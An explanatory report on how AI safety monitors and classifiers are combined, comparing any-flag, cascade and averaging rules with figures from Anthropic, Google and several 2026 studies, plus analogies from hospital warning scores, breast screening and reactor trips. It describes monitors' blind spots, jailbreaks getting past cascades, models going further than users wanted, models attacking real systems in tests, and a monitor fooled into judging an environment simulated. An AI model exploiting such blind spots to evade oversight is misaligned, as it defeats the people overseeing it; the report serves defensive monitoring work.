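For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers built on small language models. For a fair comparison, they set every system to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. With false alarms held at that level, the systems could differ only in how many attacks they let through and how much computing they used.

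The best probe came close to the separate classifiers at resisting attacks, and combining a probe with a separate classifier made the system more robust and reduced the compute it needed. One reason is that a probe and a classifier make more independent errors than two classifiers do. This independence helps because the production system averages the two scores. In a strict cascade, the second stage can overrule the first completely, but with averaging, a very high probe score still counts when the classifier's score is only moderately low. The system may therefore block some dangerous exchanges that a strict second stage would have cleared.

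The training method could reduce this independence. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probes on scores from a larger classifier they had fine-tuned from a Claude Sonnet model, so a probe might inherit some of that classifier's mistakes. Training on more than about a quarter of their full set of exchanges did not improve the probes.

*AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, points out that the first-stage probes in Google's cascade read a single middle layer of the model, while Anthropic's read all the layers. Google also monitors only the user's input. This lets it act before the model answers, but the answer might have shown whether a suspicious question led to anything harmful.

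In Google's cascade, the language model reviews only cases that the probe scores between two thresholds, so a flag above the upper threshold stands without closer review, even if it is a false alarm. This saves computing when the probe is reliable at both extremes, but the cascade cannot correct extreme scores that are wrong.

The roundup describes cyberattacks as a harder domain than the weapons Anthropic screens for. It reports that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried. It adds that both cascades were built to catch misuse by people, not a misaligned model.

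### A cascade that screens an agent's actions

Claude Code normally asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve nearly all these requests, often without reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Unlike OpenAI's monitor for customers, it decides before the action takes place. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so any closer review has to be quick.

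Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can only read or search, as well as edits to files within the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier's first stage, which answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step.

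Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the system.

| | Safe actions wrongly flagged | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

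In this system, the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, as intended, but it also causes most of the misses. Of the 1,000 attempted data leaks, the first stage missed 18, which the second stage therefore never reviewed. The second stage then wrongly cleared another 39 that the first had correctly flagged.

Anthropic could avoid those later misses by blocking everything the first stage flags. This would catch 93% of overeager actions instead of 83%, but it would also block one safe action in twelve. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would block about 780 more safe actions for each additional dangerous one it caught. That would be a poor tradeoff for a coding assistant that people use all day, but it might be acceptable for an agent with access to a power grid.

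The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses among only 52 actions. That result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

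More reasoning may not solve this, because both stages work from the same evidence. They receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the classifier did worse in a test that included both explanations and tool results. Sharing the input also saves computation, since the second stage can reuse almost all the processing from the first. But the second stage can only correct mistakes in reasoning, not supply facts missing from the shared evidence, as with the release panel whose members all read the same test results.

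Anthropic's later improvements fit this explanation. They mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

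When both stages flag an action, auto mode blocks it and tells Claude why, and Claude usually finds another way to do the task. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 safe actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If each one ended the session, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily.

Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and it ends the process if no user is available. This is also an escalation threshold, but it counts one monitor's flags over time instead of several reviewers' flags on one case. A single block is weak evidence that something is wrong with the session, but three in a row suggest the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

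To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only auto mode stopped 800 of the commands, and only the tester stopped six.

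The gap is too wide to be chance, but the study may make people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not hurt their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks.

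Both results concern people answering a stream of routine requests. A reviewer at the top of a cascade sees only the few cases that earlier stages flagged as suspicious, and so has more reason to read each one carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

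## Does a group of AI monitors catch more when any one of them can raise the alarm?

A group of monitors catches more dangerous cases when any one of them can raise the alarm, but it also raises more false alarms. In a test of seven safety monitors, no pair working this way beat the best single monitor at the same false-alarm rate. The rule did better in a fact-checking test, where majority voting had often overruled the only correct judge.

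Applied to an ensemble of monitors, the single-veto rule is an "any-flag" rule.

### Comparing at equal false-alarm rates

As with a panel of reviewers, adding a monitor to a group in which any member can raise the alarm can't reduce the number of dangerous cases caught, even if the new monitor can't tell dangerous cases from safe ones. A monitor that flagged 5% of cases at random would still catch about 5% of the dangerous cases the others missed.

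A higher catch rate is no evidence that the group works well. Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a cutoff, so a company can catch more by lowering the cutoff of the monitor it already has. The fair comparison is between the group and its best member, with cutoffs set so that both send the same share of harmless cases to full review.

The five-reviewer panel passes this test if its members judge independently. Under a single-veto rule, it escalates 99.8% of dangerous models and 41% of safe ones. If one of the five worked alone and became cautious enough to flag 41% of safe models, that reviewer would catch about 94% of dangerous models, compared with the panel's 99.8%. The 94% figure assumes that the reviewer's levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe models and one for dangerous ones.

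If all five reviewers share one judgement half the time, a panel that escalates on any single flag does worse than one reviewer with the same rate of false alarms. The panel escalates 84.9% of dangerous models and 25.5% of safe ones, while a single reviewer who flagged the same share of safe models would catch about 87% of the dangerous ones. Whether such a panel is worth having can therefore depend on how much its members' errors overlap.

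### Seven safety monitors

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran the fair comparison on seven monitors that screen requests to a chatbot. Four read the request's text, and three read the chatbot's internal activity. Karne set each monitor's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The test set was 344 harmful requests that the chatbot refused in one wording but answered in another. Monitors matter most on requests like these because the chatbot's own refusals don't stop them.

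| Arrangement | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best any-flag pair, each monitor at its own 1% | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor with a looser cutoff | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best any-flag pair with stricter cutoffs | 1% | 163 |
| All seven monitors, any-flag, with stricter cutoffs | 1% | 184 |
| Best pair with averaged scores | 1% | 133 |

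The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, catches eight more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when the single monitor is allowed as many false alarms as the pair. Without that adjustment, the difference is 45 requests. When both are held to a 1% false-alarm rate, the pair misses ten more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, and the other 20 pairs in which either monitor can raise the alarm do even worse.

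A gap of ten requests is too small to show that the pair is worse. gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests between runs, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs. In another of Karne's tests, the same monitor missed 162 requests at the 1% cutoff. The result is best treated as a tie, which is still a poor result given the extra work of running a second monitor.

The pair gains so little because its two monitors have to share one allowance of false alarms, and their false alarms hardly overlap. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the 21 pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the maximum of 2%. To bring the total back to 1%, each monitor needs a stricter cutoff, at which it flags only a little over 0.5%. At 0.5%, WildGuard's misses rise from 177 to 221, and gpt-oss-safeguard's rise from 162 to 238. The two monitors have to make up for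 these extra misses before the pair gains anything.

Correlated errors make this worse, but they were the smaller problem in this test. If the two monitors' misses had been unrelated, the best pair would have missed 149 requests instead of 163, barely beating the best single monitor. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than chance predicts, but never by more than 23 requests.

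These figures probably understate how much the monitors have in common, because the test set contains only requests that are hard to recognise. In a larger set, every monitor was between 1.1 and 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the chatbot refused as one the chatbot answered. The chatbot and the monitors both treated blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tended to overlook the same requests.

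Averaging two monitors' scores worked better than the any-flag rule for 13 of the 21 pairs. Karne ranked each request against the harmless prompts on each monitor's own scale, then averaged the two ranks. Two moderately suspicious scores could then raise an alarm together, whereas an any-flag rule ignores every score below the cutoff.

But averaging gives a weak monitor as much weight as a strong one. Averaging beat the better monitor in all seven pairs where the two monitors' individual totals of missed requests were within 25 of each other, and in none of the other 14 pairs. In all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest monitor, averaging did worse than the any-flag rule. The any-flag rule beat the better monitor in only one pair, by nine requests.

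Retraining one monitor helped far more than combining several. Karne retrained a monitor called Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in several wordings. On 88 requests held out of the training, its miss rate fell from 78% to 6%, with the cutoff still set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. But it also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain violent words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4% before retraining.

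The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts a company uses to measure it. Cutoffs that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in Karne's main collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those in another. A company comparing a group with a single monitor should therefore set the cutoffs on its own traffic. Karne tested only single requests in English, and monitors that watch an agent's actions might overlap more or less than the monitors in those tests.

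### How nine judges can be worth two

Researchers can express the overlap between judges as a number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) did this for nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

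Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of each two models were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same items. The average, r, was 0.391. For n judges, the number of effective votes is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary by chance as much as the average of the n correlated votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges this correlated would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

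The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation only slightly. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Human labellers were less correlated. Kohli estimates that ten of them would provide about 5.8 effective votes on the same sentences.

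The number of effective votes describes how a panel performs when its votes are averaged or the majority decides, so it doesn't directly show how well an any-flag rule would work. Kohli's counts allow a rough check. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The average judge was wrong on 32% of them, so two independent judges would both be wrong on about 105 items, and three would all be wrong on about 34. By this measure too, the panel is worth between two and three independent judges.

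The same counts show what would happen if any disagreement triggered a review. The judges disagreed on 681 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of them. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 of them. Escalating every disagreement would send 68% of the items to review and catch 90% of the panel's mistakes. Reviewing a random 68% would catch 68% of the mistakes, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. But acting on it requires many reviews when judges disagree this often.

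### When one objection is too few

AI judges that grade answers often approve too much. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Language models also wrote the feedback, and human experts labelled six models' feedback as valid or invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

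Under majority voting, the panel caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues also tried a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

They settled on four objections because they wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, rather than catch as many bad items as possible. With four, the estimates for the six models were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting.

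A single-veto rule would have been a poor way to estimate the share of valid feedback. The 14 judges unanimously approved only about 58% of the valid feedback, so a single veto could have rejected up to 42% of it. If 925 of 1,000 items are valid, roughly the share in this study, the four-vote rule wrongly rejects about 42 valid items and wrongly accepts about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimated share is 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. A single veto could wrongly reject nearly 390 valid items while wrongly accepting only about 20 invalid ones, and the estimate could fall to 56%.

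In a safety decision, blocking a harmless answer doesn't undo the harm from missing a dangerous one. The four-vote rule still misses 69% of the invalid feedback. A single veto would catch nearly three quarters of it, since just over a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. Switching from four votes to one could add about 11 wrong rejections for each extra catch. Even with these judges, a single veto would be better than the four-vote rule if a miss were much more than 11 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

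Missing votes also hurt the majority rule more than the minority veto. In 9.7% of cases a judge failed to give a usable label, for example because it left out part of the required format. The majority rule needed eight votes of "valid", so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection, and the largest error was 14.8 points. That error fell to 4.8 points only after the researchers repaired many of the labels, leaving 3.5% missing. The minority veto counts objections, so missing votes hardly affected it.

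The minority veto counts a missing judgment as approval, as does the "anyone may object" wording. This made the veto's estimates more accurate here because most of the feedback was valid, but it would be dangerous in a safety system whose monitors can crash. Such a system could count objections and separately escalate any case that a monitor failed to judge.

Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the number four, so a company would need its own labelled cases to find the right number for a different task. They also used the labels to estimate how often each judge was wrong in each direction. Correcting for these errors worked better than any vote and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

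### Conflicting evidence and legal answers

In Xu (2026), *Cherry-pick Override*, three language models judged whether the evidence on each of 285 claims supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or conflicted. The dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting for 150 of the claims. A majority of the models recognised 77.3% of these conflicts, but in 28 of the 150 cases the panel answered that the evidence simply supported or refuted the claim.

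Xu had complete votes for 27 of those 28 errors. In 14 of them, all three judges made the same mistake. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to pick a side.

Under a "conflict-if-any" rule, the panel answered "conflicting" if any member voted for it. The panel then recognised 89.3% of the conflicts, 18 more than before, but its accuracy on 100 claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67%. The trade looks reasonable in this sample because more than half the claims were conflicting. If only one claim in ten were conflicting and the rest were one-sided, the rule would lose about eight correct answers for every extra conflict it recognised.

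Xu also tested a rule that accepted a one-sided verdict ("supports" or "refutes") only if the judges' average confidence was at least 0.90. This rule can be compared with the conflict-if-any rule at nearly equal false-alarm rates. The confidence rule gave a one-sided answer to 16 conflicting claims and correctly answered 65 of the 100 one-sided claims. The conflict-if-any rule gave a one-sided answer to 15 conflicting claims and correctly answered 67 one-sided claims, so a lone vote for "conflicting" was about as useful a warning as low average confidence. Xu reports the conflict-if-any results for only one of the study's two datasets.

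An any-flag rule, like any voting rule, can use only the doubts that judges record in their verdicts. Xu separately asked newer models whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them answered reliably enough to interpret, and each recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which its earlier verdict had picked a side without recording doubt.

The rule also achieves little when judges almost never object. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three models to check answers about contracts, one point at a time. The judges were supposed to label factually wrong points red. Human experts labeled 24 of 2,144 points red, while the jury labeled only one red under majority voting. When any judge's red label overrode the majority, the jury still labeled only three red.

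The jury's red labels rose to 20 when two of the three judges had extra training on examples of wrong answers. As in Karne's study, changing the judges made more difference than changing the rule. But Enguehard and colleagues report only the total, so the jury's 20 red labels may not be on the same points as the experts' 24.

Overall accuracy can't answer the question either, because wrong points were only about 1% of the total. A jury could miss all of them and lose about one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy was 0.854 for majority voting, 0.852 when any red label took priority and 0.845 for the jury with the retrained judges.

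### Which rule suits which monitors

Only Karne's results come from safety monitoring. The other four studies had AI judges grade feedback, compare sentences, check facts or review legal answers. They are good evidence that AI judges share errors and approve too readily, but weaker evidence about which threshold a safety system should use. None of the five studies tested a group of monitors against an attacker who adapts to them.

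An any-flag rule makes most sense when monitors look for different dangers. If one monitor looks for cyberattacks and another for help with biological weapons, the biology monitor's failure to flag a hacking request is no evidence that the request is safe. A majority vote or an average would still count it against the cyber monitor's alarm. None of these studies tested monitors with different targets. Karne's monitors all looked for harmful requests in general, and an any-flag rule adds least in that case.

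Karne's results support averaging the scores of monitors that look for the same danger and are about equally good. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to average a probe's score with a classifier's in its production system. If one monitor is much better than the other, the company should give it more weight in the average or use it alone.

Averaging monitors' scores requires a comparable scale. If many monitors give only a yes or no, the natural choice is to raise the alarm when at least k of the n monitors flag a case, and testing on labelled cases can show which k is best. Jain and colleagues' result suggests that the best k can be well below a majority, even when one flag is too few.

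Majority voting has the weakest support here for catching rare dangers. It had the highest accuracy of the legal juries, by 0.002, but gave only one red label. It suits decisions where the two kinds of error are about equally common and equally bad, but even then Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge.

Before adding a monitor, a company can loosen the cutoff of its best existing monitor until that monitor raises as many false alarms as the proposed group would, then compare what the single monitor and the group each miss.

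## What do the false alarms cost?

A false alarm uses reviewers' time and computing, and causes delay. Frequent false alarms also lead reviewers to give the next alarm less attention. The number of extra alarms for each additional danger caught varies enormously. At one English hospital, calling a doctor for any single extreme vital sign would have meant about 1,000 more calls for each additional patient found. In a breast-screening programme, a second radiologist found one more cancer for every seven or eight extra women recalled.

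### Reviewers' time

Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions a day and flags 0.1% of them, nearly all harmless. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the 1,000 flags take 167 hours to review each day. With five such monitors that err independently, any of which can send a session to review, the share flagged rises to 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.499%. Reviewers then have 4,990 flags a day to check, which takes 832 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours per shift checking flags, the company needs 139 reviewers a day instead of 28.

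Independent monitors add to the load because they flag different harmless sessions. If all five flagged the same ones, the load would stay at 167 hours. The pairs of monitors in Karne's test were close to the case with the highest load, because their false alarms hardly overlapped.

Requiring two flags would cut the load to about ten sessions a day if the monitors' mistakes were independent, because two monitors would rarely flag the same safe session. Real monitors' mistakes would overlap more. If 5% of each monitor's false alarms came from sessions wrongly flagged by all five, the total would be about 59. The company could instead keep the any-flag rule and add a second stage. If that stage wrongly confirmed 2% of the safe sessions it received, as in the earlier cascade, people would have about 100 sessions left to read each day, which would take 17 hours.

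Anthropic filters its internal alerts in this way. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, about 50 trajectories (records of what a model did during a task) reach its researchers each week. Even at an hour each, reviewing them would be little more than one person's job. But the monitors check only a sample of some kinds of traffic, in places as little as 0.02%, so a short queue doesn't mean the monitors raise few false alarms. The commentary doesn't give how long researchers spend on the 50 cases or the share that turn out to be harmless.

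### Delay

A review team that is nearly always busy will have long queues even if it has enough staff for an average day. Flags arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save up the time they spend idle on a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

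where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The last column below applies the formula to a single specialist team that reviews whole models.

| Share of time busy | Wait for a ten-minute review | Wait for a two-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 18 weeks |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 38 weeks |

When a reviewer goes from 90% to 95% busy, the workload grows by only about 6%, but the wait more than doubles. Waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue, but the backlog still grows if the work exceeds their capacity. If a team can do 800 hours of reviewing a day and receives flags that need 832 hours, then after a month each new flag waits more than a day.

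The effect of an overloaded review team depends on whether the flagged activity is paused or continues while the alert waits. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to disprove a top-priority alert before pausing the activity. With one reviewer and ten-minute reviews, 11% of alerts would wait more than 30 minutes for review if the reviewer were busy half the time, and 67% would if the reviewer were busy 90% of the time. Most of those alerts would lead to needless pauses. If the activity could continue until someone reviewed the alert, the same backlog would give a dangerous agent more time. To keep waits short in either case, the company has to pay for reviewers who are often idle.

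OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify the delays or say how many came from false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built during a pause in its evaluations to detect models trying to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm can therefore end a whole task, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode it leads to one retry.

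### Computing

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% or so to the computing it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The total increase is unknown because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI didn't say what share of its computing it monitors. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

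The 20% also covers more than false alarms, because OpenAI's probes run on every token whether or not they flag anything. The share of a cascade's computing that goes to false alarms depends on its design. In the earlier example of a million actions, where the second monitor used 100 times as much computing per action as the first, checking flagged actions takes 83% of the computing, and nearly all of those actions are safe. Halving the first monitor's false alarms would cut total computing by about 42%.

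Computing power is still far easier to get than staff time. After discovering that its models had attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read them, or some 850 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

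An AI reviewer may save that time but make mistakes a person would not. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the same incidents, and the monitors missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitors had concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### One extreme vital sign or a combined score?

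Hospitals have measured the effect of adding a single-flag trigger. Many use the National Early Warning Score, which gives a patient up to three points for each abnormal measurement, such as pulse or breathing rate, and adds up the points. Under the original 2012 guidance, nurses were to call a doctor when the total reached five or when any one measurement was extreme enough to score three, even if all the others were normal.

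*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested each trigger on 942,887 past sets of measurements from Portsmouth's hospitals. It counted a patient as found if the rule would have required a call to a doctor in the 24 hours before a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care.

| Rule | Calls per day | Patients found per day | Share of patients found |
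|---|---|---|---|
| Total of five or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of five or more, or any one sign scoring three | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The combined score requires about 74 calls for each patient it finds, so most of its alarms are false too. The 87 additional calls a day are much less productive, finding one more patient about every 11 days, or roughly one per 960 calls.

The single-sign trigger did better when Jarvis and colleagues used only one randomly chosen set of measurements per patient, raising the share found from 70.5% to 75.2%. Each patient actually had about 20 sets, so the combined score often caught at a later reading what it had missed at an earlier one. A monitor that follows an agent through a long session also gets several chances, so a single-flag rule may add less there than in a one-off decision. Those later chances help little if the agent's first harmful action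 is irreversible.

The study may understate how well single signs predict bad outcomes. Nurses could call for help whenever they were worried, and they may have acted sooner for patients with one striking abnormality, which would have prevented some of those outcomes. A temperature of 35°C or below did predict cardiac arrest better than a total score of five. Jarvis and colleagues therefore suggest that a single sign might still trigger a call for help, but only at more extreme values than those that score three.

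The 2017 version of the guidance keeps the single-sign trigger but ranks it lower. In the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), one sign scoring three means low-to-medium risk and an urgent response on the ward, while a total of five or six is the "key threshold for urgent response". This grading makes a single sign less burdensome to act on without ignoring it.

A combined score also misses cases and raises false alarms. Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025), in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, reviewed 264 such transfers at a Norwegian hospital. In the 24 hours before transfer, 62% of the patients had reached a total of five and 46% a total of seven. In a later year, the hospital's wards recorded 12,212 totals of five or more, including 4,282 of seven or more. Lowering the threshold from seven to five therefore means about 184 extra evaluations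 for each additional transfer flagged.

The other 38% never reached five, and half of them never scored above two or three. Internal bleeding and heart-rhythm problems were more common in this group, and no practical threshold would have caught most of them. The right threshold also differed between wards in the hospital. On the lung disease and cancer ward, a quarter of all scores were five or higher, compared with 4% on the orthopaedic surgery ward. A company that monitors both customer-service chats and security research has a similar reason not to use one cutoff for both.

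More recent evidence favours single signs. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025) reports that calling the rapid-response team for individual warning signs outperformed using a combined score. It attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold and a wider range of signs. The usual combined-score rule requires seven points for a call, so the new system both stopped adding up the signs and made it easier to call, and it is hard to tell which change helped. Detecting a patient's deterioration is useful only if the response works, and the paper also cites a 2021 Cochrane review, which concluded that early warning and rapid-response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

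### Second and third readers in breast screening

Breast screening is closer to a panel of reviewers. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either flags a case, it goes to a consensus meeting, where reviewers decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. One flag therefore leads to a fuller review but doesn't settle the result.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second radiologist's flags led to the recall of another 612 women, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. That share is lower, but still far higher than the share of correct alarms from the hospital's single-sign trigger.

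In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI system alongside the two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. A flag from any one of the three sent the case to the consensus meeting.

| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
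| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

The meeting cleared 83% of the extra cases, so most of the AI's false alarms led to a discussion but not a recall. Finding each additional cancer still took 86 discussions and 15 recalls. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, but all nine were a type that tends to be less aggressive, so finding them early may matter less. The AI also missed 13 cancers that a radiologist flagged, including four of an aggressive type. Nobody yet knows how many cancers all three readers missed.

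If the AI had replaced one radiologist, screening would have found about 110 cancers, with 1,848 discussions and 704 recalls. That is nearly as many cancers as all three readers found, with about half the extra discussions and a tenth of the extra recalls. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial published in 2023, produced a similar result. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250.

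The same review describes another Swedish trial, MASAI, in which the AI sent low- and medium-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings. This arrangement found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading, with the same false-positive rate and 44% less reading. The increase in cancers detected was of borderline statistical significance, but the reduction in work was clear. A company could likewise use its monitors to decide which cases get two human reviewers.

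The consensus meeting matters as much as the number of readers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites research showing that double reading leads to more recalls than single reading if there is no meeting, and fewer if there is one. But consensus decisions are sometimes wrong, and two earlier studies found that women cleared at a meeting were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women whom neither reader had flagged. A flag can therefore be informative even after a full review has cleared the case, so an AI company might watch a model more closely after release if it had been flagged and then cleared.

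### Sensors that can shut down a reactor

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut them down, or "trip" them, when sensors detect danger. Under one-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the plant, while two-of-three voting requires at least two of three sensors to agree. Engineers must prevent needless trips as well as failures to trip, because an abrupt shutdown stops production and can strain equipment.

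Suppose each sensor fails to respond in 1% of emergencies and gives a false signal once every ten years, from a fault that takes a day to repair. Suppose also that the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Failures to trip, per 10,000 emergencies | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | One in 10 years |
| One-of-two | 1 | One in 5 years |
| Two-of-three | 3 | One in about 6,000 years |

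Two-of-three voting gives up a little protection and removes almost all the needless trips. One-of-two voting is still attractive where a needless trip does little harm, or where a third sensor is hard to fit.

If 5% of each sensor's failures and false signals come from a cause that affects all the sensors, such as a calibration error, one-of-two voting fails in about 6 of 10,000 emergencies and two-of-three in about 8. Needless trips under two-of-three voting rise to about one every 200 years. Shared faults then cause most of the failures under either rule, so engineers gain more by using different kinds of sensor than by changing the voting rule.

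This example doesn't apply well to disagreements among people, because a lone reviewer may have noticed something the others didn't look at. The sensors all measure the same quantity, so a lone signal probably comes from a broken instrument. The example applies better to monitors that can stop an agent automatically, where a flag immediately interrupts the agent's work and a second monitor of a different kind can check the flag at once.

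### When most alarms are false

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. Jarvis et al. and Torvik et al. both warn of it, but neither measured it.

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people in laboratory experiments roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. When a miss is much worse than a wasted check, they should respond to every alarm instead. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) studied computer reminders to 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one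 they received during a patient's visit. Some of the reminders they dismissed may have been useless, so this doesn't show that patients suffered.

Anthropic's paid testers saw mostly harmless requests and refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The study didn't vary the share of harmless requests, so it can't show how much of the testers' inattention came from false alarms.

A modest loss of reviewers' attention could cancel the benefit of an any-flag rule. Suppose 20 of the million daily sessions are dangerous, and each monitor independently catches 70% of them. With one monitor, one flag in 72 is real, so a reviewer sees a dangerous session about every 12 hours of work. With five monitors and an any-flag rule, that drops to one flag in about 250, or one dangerous session about every 42 hours.

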